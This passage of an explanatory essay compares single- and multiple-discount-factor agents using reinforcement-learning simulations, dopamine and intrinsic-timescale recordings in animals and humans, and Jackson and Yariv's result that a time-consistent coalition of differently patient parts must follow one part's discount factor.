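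Agents with several discount factors could also report the timing before they had finished learning. Half-learned values for a single reward are all too low by the same proportion, so their ratios are still right. An agent with one discount factor has no ratios to use, so it can wrongly judge a long path it has travelled often to be shorter than a path it hardly knows.

In a second simulation, the agent had to choose its way through a branching maze. Most positions gave random rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct turn at each of two forks led to a guaranteed reward of 1. The agent had only three trips to learn from. At the first fork, the guaranteed reward was far ahead, and choices based on short-sighted values were little better than guesses. At the second, the reward was close, and far-sighted values were misleading because they included all the random rewards beyond it. Agents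 with a single discount factor of 0.6 chose correctly 77% of the time, and those with a single factor of 0.99 did so 83% of the time. An agent with both factors reached 94%.

In this maze, a policy network that had learned from success and failure read both sets of values and picked the direction. This closely resembles the captain with two forecasts. In a third simulation, where a program lands a spacecraft, most of the values are not used to choose actions. The program acts only on its values with a factor of 0.99, and learns values for 25 other factors only to improve its internal picture of the task.

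The policy network makes the final choice of action, so a critic could say that it is the controller under another name. But it doesn't set the targets for the values, which come from the rewards and the learning rule. A more awkward question is where the network's own standard of success comes from. In the track simulation where random rewards obscured the real one, Masset and colleagues scored the agent on whether it could report the true value at a discount factor of 0.9. Other horizons helped the agent estimate that value, but the correct answer did not depend on them.

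The one-agent view therefore has two forms, which are easy to confuse. The agent in the simulated track has many horizons in its predictions but one in its goal, while the average that produced the hyperbola has many horizons in the goal itself. Only an agent of the first form should make time-consistent plans. The second form removes the separate parties but leaves the present bias they were supposed to explain.

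### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, seem to signal the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. If the brain learns at many time horizons, different dopamine neurons might signal errors computed with different discount factors. Masset and colleagues looked for this in mice.

In the first task, each of four odours signalled that water would come after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The team analysed 50 dopamine neurons. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response shrank gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Masset told Harvard University that such variation had previously been treated as noise.

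The variation carried usable information about time. The team estimated the neurons' discount factors from half of the trials, then used them to infer the expected delay from responses in the other half. The estimates were close to the true delays, but the match disappeared when the team shuffled the neurons' identities. For the three longer delays, though not for the shortest, this method did better than one that assumed a single discount factor.

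The second task used a virtual corridor that moved past the mouse at a steady speed for 7.35 seconds before a reward. As the reward approached, activity rose significantly in 53 of 90 neurons and fell significantly in 32. The same error rule can explain both patterns if the neurons have different discount factors. Suppose the value of the mouse's position grows by 25% a step. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 subtracts the current value from $0.9 \times 1.25 = 1.125$ times that value, so its error is positive and increases as the value does. With a factor of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75, so the error is negative and becomes steadily more so. With a factor of 0.8, the error is zero at every step.

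The team recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its factor in the other at 0.45, which is moderate, although noise in both measurements would lower the correlation. Using the factors from the corridor, the team could also decode the three longer delays in the odour task better than chance. A neuron's horizon therefore seems to depend partly on the cell itself, as well as on the task. It may also depend on where the cell is, since *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes regional differences in monkeys.

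These are the best data so far for many time horizons within one animal, but they cover a narrow range of timescales. With a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward's weight falls to 37% in 1.7 seconds. For a neuron with a discount factor one standard deviation above average, the same fall takes less than four seconds. The walker's cake involved a delay of a day and a half, and the recordings do not show that the brain handles such delays in the same way.

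The mice did not choose between rewards in either task, so the recordings also cannot show how the horizons combine when an animal decides. The only measure of the animals' impatience was how much they licked in anticipation, and it did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors in either task. Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain might recruit neurons with different horizons to suit a task. Their finding makes it plausible that an animal's hyperbolic discount curve comes from a mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially, but nobody has yet observed this mixing directly.

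It is also unclear how separate the components are. The account of the corridor above assumes that all the neurons share one estimate of value. A model in which each neuron has its own estimate, and all share only an expectation of when the reward will come, gave similar results. Masset and colleagues treat the two models as ends of a scale, and say that a little sharing keeps most of the advantages of many horizons. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's chain of ten situations shows why complete sharing would be a disadvantage.

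### Whether components are agents

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, describes the opposite case in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI system Claude. He wants a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies made of departments, that uses the same type of object at every level. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts something as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict it. Kulveit is interested in systems that pass this test on at least two levels, but admits he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents an agent itself.

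In the discussion below the post, a commenter asked whether the important question was still what the agents at the top were like. Kulveit replied that the top level need not be the strongest, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency as a group but not much. He also expected the first artificial general intelligence to be a composite, much as a human mind is. The commenter objected that a human mind is modelled "very poorly" as several agents. They said that describing it that way is possible but not very useful, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They expected AI systems, too, to have components that differ in their abilities and tendencies without being much like agents.

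The remark about popularity is weak, because Kurth-Nelson and Redish worked in a neuroscience department when they named their micro-agents, and the methods section of Masset and colleagues describes individual neurons as "independent agents". The remark about useful work is much stronger, and these two papers support it. If we replace "micro-agent" with "estimate" throughout, every prediction about discounting stays the same. Kulveit's own test leads to the same conclusion, since it also depends on whether the description is useful.

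This verdict applies only to small components. A dopamine neuron that discounts at 0.56 per second probably can't take part in a negotiation, but Sotala's protectors may still be able to, as may a craving that supplies excuses when the cake is near. Kulveit says that people handle their internal conflicts differently, and that some seem to live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. If such descriptions helped predict who would relapse after a strict diet, for example, they would add something that a set of discount factors doesn't obviously provide.

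### Observations that would separate the two

Kurth-Nelson and Redish make one prediction about how separate the components are. The substances from which the body makes serotonin, another chemical messenger, can change how steeply a person discounts future rewards. If they do this by changing which micro-agents are active, and each micro-agent keeps its own values, a person who learned something under their influence might have to relearn it afterwards. This would be good evidence of separate records, but a single agent could also keep separate records.

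Trades might reveal more. *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when he has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when he has mushroom, so he never swaps. Two subagents with opposite tastes, each able to veto a trade, would behave like this. So would one person who finds swapping a nuisance. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could offer him a slightly larger slice of the pizza he already has. If he accepts, the nuisance matters less to him than the extra pizza. Then, if nuisance is his only reason for not swapping, a modestly larger slice of pepperoni should persuade him to give up his mushroom. If he refuses that trade, something stronger than nuisance is stopping him. It might be a subagent's veto, or he might be a single person with two standards who won't accept a loss on either.

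A component that exaggerated its estimates to change the agent's choice would be harder to explain without a subagent. For example, an agent might choose between 50 units now and 100 units in two steps by averaging two estimates of the later reward's present value. The patient estimate, with a discount factor of 0.9, is 81, and the impatient one, with a factor of 0.5, is 25. The average is 53, so the agent waits. If the impatient estimate fell to 0, the average would be 40.5 and the agent would take the 50 now. A subagent that wanted the 50 and understood its position would learn to understate the later reward. A component that follows the temporal-difference rule stays at 25, because the rule corrects it only for bad predictions, not when the agent chooses the other option.

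An experimenter could run this test on a simulated agent by disconnecting one estimate of the later reward from the choice and then reconnecting it. A component would produce the same estimate in both conditions, while a subagent would distort its estimate only when doing so could affect the outcome. The test is much harder to run on a brain, because researchers would need to find the estimate and change its influence while keeping the rewards the same. The nearest equivalent for a person may be to ask them to judge the same temptation both when their judgement will decide what they get and when it won't.

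## Whether the brain has separate fast and slow parts

If an agent's fast and slow parts are separate pieces of its brain, neurons with similar timescales should sit together, and recordings should show an abrupt change at the border between the parts. If fast and slow neurons are mixed throughout the brain, every region should contain both. A gradient would fall between these two patterns, with small differences between neighbouring regions, large differences between distant ones, and no border. Most of the evidence concerns time constants, because researchers can measure them while an animal does nothing.

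### Reading a timescale from spontaneous activity

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Even when nothing is happening to the animal, a neuron's firing rate wanders up and down, and its intrinsic timescale is the time constant of that wandering. Researchers usually divide a recording into short bins, count the spikes in each, and calculate how strongly the count in one bin correlates with the count a certain time later. In many neurons this autocorrelation falls roughly exponentially as the lag $t$ grows:

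$$R(t) = A\,e^{-t/\tau} + B.$$

Here $A$ is the size of the part that decays, $B$ comes from changes too slow to decay within the recording, and $\tau$ is the intrinsic timescale. With $A = 0.2$, $B = 0$ and $\tau = 100$ milliseconds, the correlation is 0.12 after 50 milliseconds, 0.07 after 100 and 0.03 after 200. If a state decays with time constant $\tau$ while random inputs keep disturbing it, its autocorrelation decays with the same $\tau$, so the method measures how long activity persists.

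Many neurons fire too rarely for counting spikes in time bins to work well. A neuron that spikes once every ten seconds leaves almost every bin empty. Pochinok, Hanganu-Opatz and Chini (2026), in *iSTTC*, point out that most methods for recordings made in short trials work for only a minority of neurons. Published timescales therefore mainly describe the neurons that are easiest to measure. The paper proposes a measure that compares spike times directly, without bins. Its errors were on average 8% smaller than the usual method's on long simulated recordings with known timescales.

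### A slow frontal cortex in monkeys

In 2014, John Murray and colleagues pooled recordings that six research groups had made in 26 macaque monkeys. They used only the part of each trial before the task began, when the monkey was holding its gaze or a lever still. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* (Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley, 2020) reviews this result and the work that followed it. Where several groups had recorded from an area, the table gives the range of their values.

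| Area | Type of cortex | Intrinsic timescale (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal area | Visual | 64–77 |
| Lateral intraparietal area | Parietal association | 91–138 |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Frontal | 127–195 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Frontal | 176–188 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Frontal | 257–340 |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Touch | 65 |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex | Touch | 149 |

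The areas' ranges overlap, since one research group's parietal neurons were slower than another's prefrontal neurons. But within each group's data, timescales always lengthened from visual to parietal to lateral prefrontal to cingulate cortex. Except for orbitofrontal cortex, this order closely matched the areas' anatomical rank, which researchers infer from the pattern of long-range connections. Slower areas also kept a trace of past rewards for longer. In the three areas where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the trace lasted roughly ten times as long as the intrinsic timescale.

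Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston had predicted an order of this kind, with fast activity near the senses and slow activity towards the front. But the slowest area in the table has a time constant of about a third of a second, less than the time the walker takes for one step. Activity that fades so quickly can't by itself keep a twenty-minute errand in mind. The recordings support the predicted order of the areas, but they don't show that the frontal cortex works on the timescale of plans.

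In people, researchers mostly rely on functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that are much slower than spikes. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* (Shafiei, Bagautdinova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two samples, of 565 and 729 people, aged 8 to 22. In both, timescales were longer on average in association cortex, which combines information from many sources, than in the cortex for sensing and moving. Across all regions, a region's rank on the axis from sensorimotor to association cortex correlated with its timescale at 0.37 in one sample and 0.27 in the other, and only the 0.37 correlation was statistically significant. Timescales in association cortex lengthened with age, while those in sensory and motor cortex hardly changed.

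Shafiei and colleagues measured timescale as the area under the positive part of the autocorrelation curve. For an exponential curve with starting height $A$ and decay time constant $\tau$, this area is $A\tau$, so a stronger autocorrelation can give the same result as a slower one. A reviewer of *Intrinsic timescales as an organizational principle of neural processing*, a study of the whole macaque brain, raised this problem and noted that the strength seems to vary between regions. The human results agree with the monkey recordings but are a less direct measure of persistence.

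### Slower neurons below the cortex

The picture changes when researchers look outside the cortex. Shi, Zeraati and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, a preprint, analysed recordings from 223 areas in 115 mice. After each session of a decision task, the mice spent ten minutes in the dark with their heads held still, and received no images or rewards. Shi and colleagues allowed each neuron up to four timescales by fitting a sum of exponential curves,

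$$R(t) = \sum_i c_i\,e^{-t/\tau_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the weight of the timescale $\tau_i$. The fit was good for 11,468 of the 27,960 neurons. Of these, 4,294 needed one timescale, 5,715 needed two, 1,451 needed three and eight needed four, so 63% of the well-fitted neurons had more than one.

To compare neurons, Shi and colleagues took the weighted average of each neuron's timescales. For example, a neuron with 80% of its weight at 50 milliseconds and 20% at one second has an average of 0.24 seconds. The median of these averages was 0.16 seconds in the forebrain, which includes the cortex, 0.76 seconds in the midbrain and 0.89 seconds in the hindbrain. The slowest large structures were the pons and the cerebellum, both in the hindbrain. Fitting a single curve to each neuron gave similar results.

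Murray's pattern appeared again within the cortex, but more weakly. Across 36 cortical areas, the correlation between median timescale and anatomical rank was 0.41, so rank accounts for about a sixth of the variation between areas. Across 22 areas of the thalamus, a structure deep in the forebrain that exchanges signals with the cortex, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. These results are weak evidence that the two structures differ, because with only 22 areas even a correlation of 0.41 would have just missed significance.

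In mice at rest, the typical neuron in the hindbrain is slower than the typical neuron in the forebrain, so the brain is not a slow cortex on top of faster parts. The cortex does have its own modest gradient of speeds. The hindbrain may be slower partly because it regulates breathing, circulation and digestion, which can require it to combine signals over minutes or hours.

Eye movements provide a clearer example of what slow activity does. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes neurons in the brainstem of larval zebrafish that turn signals about eye velocity into a signal about eye position. Even within one larva, the time over which these neurons' firing decays ranges from half a second to 50 seconds. This lasting activity holds the eye where other signals have sent it, because an eye that has just moved will drift back unless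 something holds it in place.

A defender of hierarchy could respond that the controller is in the brainstem rather than the frontal cortex. Shi and colleagues suggest that the brainstem, which has connections in both directions with the rest of the brain, may broadcast the body's needs to other areas. If the walker goes to the shop because of hunger, a slow process in the brainstem is helping to set the goal, and the frontal cortex may only be working out how to reach it. The recordings are compatible with this, but they come from mice that had no task to perform.

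### Fast and slow neurons in the same area

Murray and colleagues calculated one timescale for each brain area by pooling its neurons. Cavanagh and colleagues describe later studies that estimated a timescale for each neuron separately and found a wide range of timescales within every area they examined. Even the anterior cingulate cortex, the slowest area in the table, contained many fast neurons.

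Pooling can make two areas look like different kinds of tissue when they contain the same kinds of neurons. Suppose that every neuron has a timescale of either 50 or 500 milliseconds. If 20% of the neurons are slow in one area and 50% are slow in another, the average timescales are 140 and 275 milliseconds. Both averages would be plausible entries in the table, although no neuron in either area has a timescale near them. An increase in average timescale from sensory to frontal cortex could therefore come from a gradual increase in the proportion of slow neurons.

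Shi and colleagues tested how well location predicts a neuron's timescale. Which of the 223 areas a neuron was in explained only 2.5% of the variation between neurons, while gene activity in the surrounding 0.2-millimetre cube of tissue explained 14%. Single-neuron estimates are noisy, which lowers both figures, but they can still be compared. Timescales vary within anatomical areas, and part of that variation follows local cell types.

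There is also no obvious gap between fast neurons and slow ones. Above a certain minimum, the timescales in every major structure were consistent with a power law with an exponent close to 2. This means that if 100 neurons in a sample have timescales above one second, about 50 have timescales above two seconds and about 25 above four. A log-normal distribution, which also has no gap, fitted about as well. The mouse recordings show a continuous spread of timescales, whereas a system of the kind that Ando and Simon described would normally produce separate clusters of fast and slow ones.

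Connections between cells can produce the spread of timescales even if no cell is slow. Shi and colleagues also showed this in simulated networks where every unit had the same built-in time constant. In a simple linear network, activity is a sum of patterns, each of which decays at its own rate $\lambda$ and so has a timescale of $1/\lambda$. Suppose the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per second. Then 10% of the patterns have rates below 2, and so timescales longer than half a second. Timescales are longer than one second for 5% of the patterns and longer than two seconds for 2.5%. Each doubling of the timescale halves the number of patterns that exceed it, as in the recordings.

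This requires some rates to be close to zero, so the network must be close to the point where its activity would grow without limit. Shi and colleagues found that chaotic networks with a few very strong connections can produce the same distribution without such fine tuning. Their models leave out most of the biology, including the differences between cell types. Still, they show that slow activity can belong to a whole network, as the distributed view holds, so it might be impossible, even in principle, to remove a single "slow part".

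Fast and slow neurons in the same area may still do different work. Cavanagh and colleagues report that prefrontal neurons with longer timescales carried more information about the value of the option a monkey was choosing. In the orbitofrontal cortex, these neurons kept signalling that value until the outcome arrived. These findings are the best reason to suspect that the brain has functional parts that a map of areas would not show.

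The mouse data give this idea limited support. Across the whole brain, neurons that responded to the animal's choice or to reward had longer timescales than other neurons, while those that responded to the image did not. But when Shi and colleagues tested twelve major structures separately, they found no significant difference for choice in any of them. They found a significant difference for reward only in olfactory areas, the hippocampal formation and the striatum, which is involved in choosing actions. Some of the whole-brain difference may arise because slow structures contain more neurons that respond to choice and reward.

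### What resting activity cannot show about control

A long timescale shows that activity persists, but not why. A neuron may hold a signal itself, or it may follow a slowly changing input. The mice in the dark could still make small movements, so a hindbrain neuron that looks slow may be following slow bouts of movement. Kokotovic's two systems raise the same problem, since they had identical time constants but the slow part followed the fast one in only one system.

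The timescale of a brain area can also change. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* reports that the same neurons can be faster or slower depending on what the animal is attending to. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* reports that the parietal cortex can alter the timescales of the prefrontal cortex. If the prefrontal cortex is slow partly because of signals from a faster area, its slowness is weak evidence that it is in charge.

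The methods also limited how slow a process these studies could detect. Shi and colleagues fitted their curves to lags of up to five seconds, and Murray and colleagues had only about the first second of each trial. Neither group could detect a state that lasts for the minutes or hours an errand takes. The brain may hold such states in the strengths of its connections, which might not show up in a neuron's spontaneous firing.

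An intrinsic timescale is a time constant of neural activity, not a time horizon, which is how far ahead the animal predicts. To measure a horizon, an experimenter has to use a task in which the animal can expect future events.

### Three reward horizons in the rat striatum

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in three regions of the rat striatum. They made cells there produce a protein that glows more brightly in the presence of dopamine, and recorded the glow through optical fibres. Many researchers associate the first region, the dorsolateral striatum, with movement, the dorsomedial striatum with cognition, and the ventral striatum with emotion and motivation.

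Spontaneous changes in dopamine were fastest in the dorsolateral striatum, slower in the dorsomedial striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum. The click of a food dispenser raised dopamine in all three regions, but in the dorsolateral striatum the rise stayed above half its peak for an average of only 121 milliseconds.

Mohebi and colleagues then measured how far back the dopamine signal reflected past rewards. Rats poked their noses into ports where the chance of a reward changed without warning. Dopamine rises less when a reward is expected, so the size of each rise indicates how much reward was expected. The team estimated that expectation with a running total, which went up by one at each reward and otherwise decayed with a time constant $\tau$. They tested values of $\tau$ from 1 to 2,500 seconds to find the best fit to the dopamine in each region. The best-fitting time constant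 was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial and longest in the ventral.

To measure how far ahead each region predicts reward, they trained five rats with tones that signalled a likely food pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was almost as large as the response to an unexpected pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum, the response to that tone was much smaller than the response to the pellet, as though even half a second's delay made the pellet worth much less. Exponential and hyperbolic discount curves fitted to the responses both put the three regions in the same order as before.

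A simulation helped to explain a puzzling result from another task, in which tones signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of food about three seconds later. The dorsolateral striatum responded only weakly to all the tones, and the ventral striatum was slow to distinguish them. Mohebi and colleagues built a network with three separate sections, whose discounting time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds were chosen to represent the three regions, not measured in rats. A reward 3.1 seconds away keeps 21% of its value in the first section, 73% in the second and nearly all of it in the third, which accounts for the weak dorsolateral response. The ventral striatum's slow learning has a different cause. Trials came about 25 seconds apart and half of them ended in food, so a circuit with a horizon of 1,000 seconds predicts about twenty pellets after any of the tones. The prediction should differ between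 tones by less than one pellet, and such a small difference is hard to learn.

This is the clearest evidence that regions of one brain can differ in horizon. Regions with longer time constants also had longer horizons, even though in theory an agent can set the two separately. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that if each region applies the same discount factor whenever its state changes, a region whose state changes more often will discount faster per second.

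It is less clear whether the striatum has three parts or a continuous gradient. The paper's title uses the word "gradient", but measurements at three places can't show whether the horizon changes smoothly or in steps between them. Each fibre also collected light from dopamine released by many cells, so the recordings can't show whether cells within one region differ from each other, as Masset and colleagues found for single dopamine neurons in mice. Mohebi and colleagues add that the circuits through the striatum overlap, and they leave open how the brain settles disagreements between horizons. Their simulation had no such disagreements because all three sections fed into a single network that chose the action.

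### One value signal or two in human choice

In people, the question has mostly concerned the conflict between rewards now and rewards later. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) used functional MRI to scan people as they chose between the two. According to *Brain regions battle decision making dominance*, in *Diagnostic Imaging*, the 14 volunteers were offered gift certificates worth $5 to $40, with the larger ones available after a wait of two to six weeks.

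McClure and colleagues found that areas of the limbic system with links to dopamine neurons were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately. The lateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex were equally active at every delay. People tended to choose the later reward when these frontal and parietal areas were relatively more active.

The result fits a standard formula for present bias. An immediate reward keeps its full value, and a reward $t$ days away keeps $\beta\delta^t$ of it, where $\delta$ is an ordinary daily discount factor and $\beta$ is a penalty for anything that isn't immediate. Dividing every value by $\beta$ changes no choices. A delayed reward then has a weight of $\delta^t$, and an immediate one has a weight of

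$$\frac{1}{\beta} = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

If $\beta = 0.8$, this is 1.25. We could attribute the 1 to a patient system that values rewards at all delays, and the extra 0.25 to an impatient system that responds only to immediate ones. But showing that the two systems exist would take separate evidence, because a single process could also compute the whole formula.

Kable and Glimcher (2007) disputed the two-system account in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. People chose between an immediate sum, which was the same in every trial, and a delayed sum, whose size and delay varied. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the delayed sum's subjective value, calculated from each person's choices. The two-system account had assigned these areas to the impatient system,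 so they should have responded little to delayed rewards.

The two experiments varied different things. McClure and colleagues compared choices that included an immediate reward with choices that did not, but the two kinds of choice also differ in total value. For example, a hypothetical person who discounts hyperbolically with $k = 0.05$ per day would value $20 today at 20 and $30 in four weeks at 12.5, a total of 32.5. If both rewards came two weeks later, she would value them at 11.8 and 9.7, a total of 21.4. A brain area whose activity was proportional to total value would therefore be about 50% more active when one of the rewards was immediate, even if nothing in the brain treated immediate rewards as special.

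Kable and Glimcher avoided this problem but created another. They offered the same immediate reward on every trial, so any extra response to it would have been constant, and their analysis could not have detected it. Their result is strong evidence against areas that respond only to immediate rewards, but it does not rule out areas that respond to all rewards and more strongly to immediate ones.

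An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing pairs of rewards with the same subjective values. For the invented person, $34 in two weeks is worth 20 and $38.75 in six weeks is worth 12.5, the same values as $20 today and $30 in four weeks. A brain area that tracks subjective value should respond equally to both pairs, while an area with a special response to immediate rewards should be more active for the pair that includes $20 today.

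Later work has not restored the simple division. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the original findings to thirsty people choosing between drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to money or to waits of several weeks, but the study again compared choices that included an immediate reward with choices that did not. Other imaging work suggests a different division, in which some signals reflect a reward's size and others its delay, and the dorsal striatum may help to combine them.

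The rat results are a further problem for the two-system account. Mohebi and colleagues found the longest horizon of their three regions in the ventral striatum, which the two-system account places on the impatient side in humans. They acknowledge that some imaging studies have suggested especially fast discounting there, but argue that their result fits many experiments in which the ventral striatum helps animals to work for delayed rewards. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because even a region with a long horizon gives an immediate reward slightly more weight than a delayed one, and delays of twelve seconds in rats may have little to do with delays of six weeks in people.

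Functional MRI averages over very many neurons, so a single value signal in the scanner doesn't establish a single valuation process. If those neurons have many different discount rates, their average can still look like one signal that matches the person's own impatience. Kable and Glimcher's result is therefore much stronger evidence against two separate systems than against a mixture of discount rates.

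### Parts, a gradient or a mixture

The data on time constants fit a mixture of fast and slow neurons, in proportions that vary by region, better than separate fast and slow parts. This explains why average time constants rise along the cortex while individual areas still contain neurons of every speed. The strongest evidence for separate parts is the fivefold difference between the forebrain and the structures below it, but even there the distributions overlap widely. Horizons do differ between regions of the rat striatum, but three sites are too few to find a border.

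Fast and slow neurons might be mixed together in many brain areas and still form a coalition of two separate systems. Two firms can likewise share an office, with their staff at alternate desks, and remain two firms because people mainly deal with colleagues from their own. Whether the neurons form two systems depends on which neurons affect which, and timescales alone don't settle that. An experimenter could find the slow neurons in an area, stimulate a few of them, and record the rest. If the effects spread mainly to other slow neurons, including distant ones, the brain would have a slow part scattered through it. If fast neighbours responded just as strongly, "slow part" would be a label for one end of a continuous range.

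To tell whether time horizons change in steps or gradually across the striatum, researchers need to record from single cells or their fibres at many closely spaced points, in animals that face several delays. The animals should also have to choose between rewards. If altering the signal from the long-horizon region alone changed their choices, that would show that the region's horizon matters for behaviour. To count the region as a controller, researchers would also have to show that it sets the other regions' targets.

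## Whether consistent choice over time needs one ruling part

Parts that value every reward equally can still disagree on a plan if they differ in patience. Suppose an agent has two such parts, an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5 per step and a patient one with a factor of 0.9. The agent can have 10 units at some date or 13 units one step later. At the earlier date, the 13 units are worth 6.5 to the impatient part, which prefers the 10, and 11.7 to the patient part, which prefers to wait. Delaying both rewards equally multiplies a part's two values by the same factor, so neither part's preference changes.

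Now let the agent choose by averaging the two parts' values with equal weights.

| Steps until the 10 | Average value of the 10 | Average value of the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 |

From ten steps away, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 13. When the reward of 10 is one step away, it switches to that one, although it has learned nothing new. The impatient part's values shrink faster with delay, as in the averages that produced a hyperbola, so the patient part dominates when the rewards are far off.

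Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that, under fairly mild assumptions, every method of combining two sets of preferences is subject to the same reversal as averaging, unless it gives the decision to one part.

### What the theorem assumes

All the parts judge the same stream of outcomes, $c_0, c_1, c_2$ and so on. Part $i$ values the stream at

$$U_i = \sum_t \delta_i^{\,t}\, u_i(c_t),$$

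where $\delta_i$ is its discount factor and $u_i$ is its enjoyment of one step's outcome, which rises smoothly with the amount. The parts may enjoy outcomes differently, but each is time-consistent by itself.

The coalition also has to value every stream with a single number that varies smoothly. It must respect unanimity, preferring one stream to another whenever every part does. Its ranking of two streams must stay the same if both have the same outcome added at the front, and must ignore any steps at which the streams agree. Jackson and Yariv call these last two conditions time consistency, a label other economists have disputed.

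A coalition that meets all these conditions must use one part's discount factor. If no two parts have the same factor, that part is a dictator. Parts with the same factor are equally patient, and they can share power even if their tastes differ, because the coalition can average their enjoyments without any reversal.

In public finance, Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964) noticed how hard it was to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members discount differently. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, showed that a society's preferences can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Preferences are stationary if delaying two options equally never changes how they are ranked. Zuber let each person consume separately, whereas Jackson and Yariv require everyone to share one stream of consumption, which is closer to how motives coexist inside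 one person.

### Why a compromise on patience fails

Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), an earlier version of the same paper, contains the proof. It starts from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's result that any continuous ranking meeting the two conditions on time must be a discounted sum with a single discount factor. This leaves open which discount factor the coalition uses, but it must use only one, whether it adds up its parts' values, looks after the worst-off part or penalises inequality.

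Suppose that it compromises on 0.7. Take a steady stream and consider a change that adds 48 small units now, removes 140 at the next step and adds 100 at the step after that. To anyone with discount factor $\delta$, the change is worth

$$48 - 140\,\delta + 100\,\delta^2 = 100\,(\delta - 0.6)(\delta - 0.8).$$

This is positive when $\delta$ is below 0.6 or above 0.8, and negative in between. It equals 3 when $\delta$ is 0.5 or 0.9, and −1 when $\delta$ is 0.7. The impatient part wants the change for the early gain and the patient part wants it for the late gain, but the coalition refuses it.

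The same construction rules out any compromise between the parts' discount factors. Whatever intermediate factor the coalition picks, we can choose a change whose value is zero at a factor just below it and at another just above it, so that every part gains and the coalition loses. A simpler example rules out a factor outside the parts' range. At 0.95, the coalition would give up 92 units now for 100 at the next step, which neither part would do. The last stage of the proof shows that the coalition must also share the enjoyment function of the part whose patience it has adopted.

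This construction needs at least three steps. A change that moves rewards between only two dates cannot benefit both the impatient and the patient part while harming one whose patience lies in between. A compromise factor also works when each option is one reward at one date, as in the choice between 10 and 13. A coalition with a factor of 0.7 would take the 10 at every distance and never overrule both parts. Jackson and Yariv identify a wider class of cases where compromise works, in which any two available streams differ only by a shift of consumption in one direction. A choice between cake now and health later often has that form, so the theorem does not show that resisting cake requires a dictator. The theorem matters more for plans with several stages, such as borrowing for a course that pays off years later.

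Letting the discount factor change with delay does not help much either. Jackson and Yariv show that if the parts enjoy outcomes in the same way and the coalition respects unanimity, a coalition with such a discount factor is equivalent to a weighted average of its parts. It then has present bias unless one part has all the weight.

Voting fails in a different way. For example, three parts with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 might choose by majority between a steady stream and two changes to it. Plan P adds 1 in the first step, removes 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Plan Q adds 2, removes 6 and adds 3 in the same steps. The parts value the options as follows, relative to the steady stream.

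| Option | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan P | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Plan Q | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

One majority prefers P to the steady stream, another prefers Q to P, and a third prefers the steady stream to Q. The coalition's preferences are therefore circular, like those of the man who paid to swap fruit. Jackson and Yariv, who devised the example, prove that such cycles exist whenever there are three or more voters, no majority shares the same discount factor, and the range of possible streams is unrestricted.

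### People who choose for others

Jackson and Yariv also had people combine the preferences of others. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), three quarters of the participants showed present bias in this role and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. According to the working paper, 60 people at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. Their choices determined other participants' pay but not their own.

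One pair of choices offered 105 tokens at once or 160 tokens a step later. The first member of the group had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had a discount factor of 0.9, and the third received 80 tokens either way.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one step later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
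| 105 tokens after one step | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two steps | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Anyone who maximises the total takes the earlier reward in the first choice and the later one in the second. More than a third of the participants made both of these choices. Over all such pairs, only one person in sixty never reversed. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also put some weight on equality.

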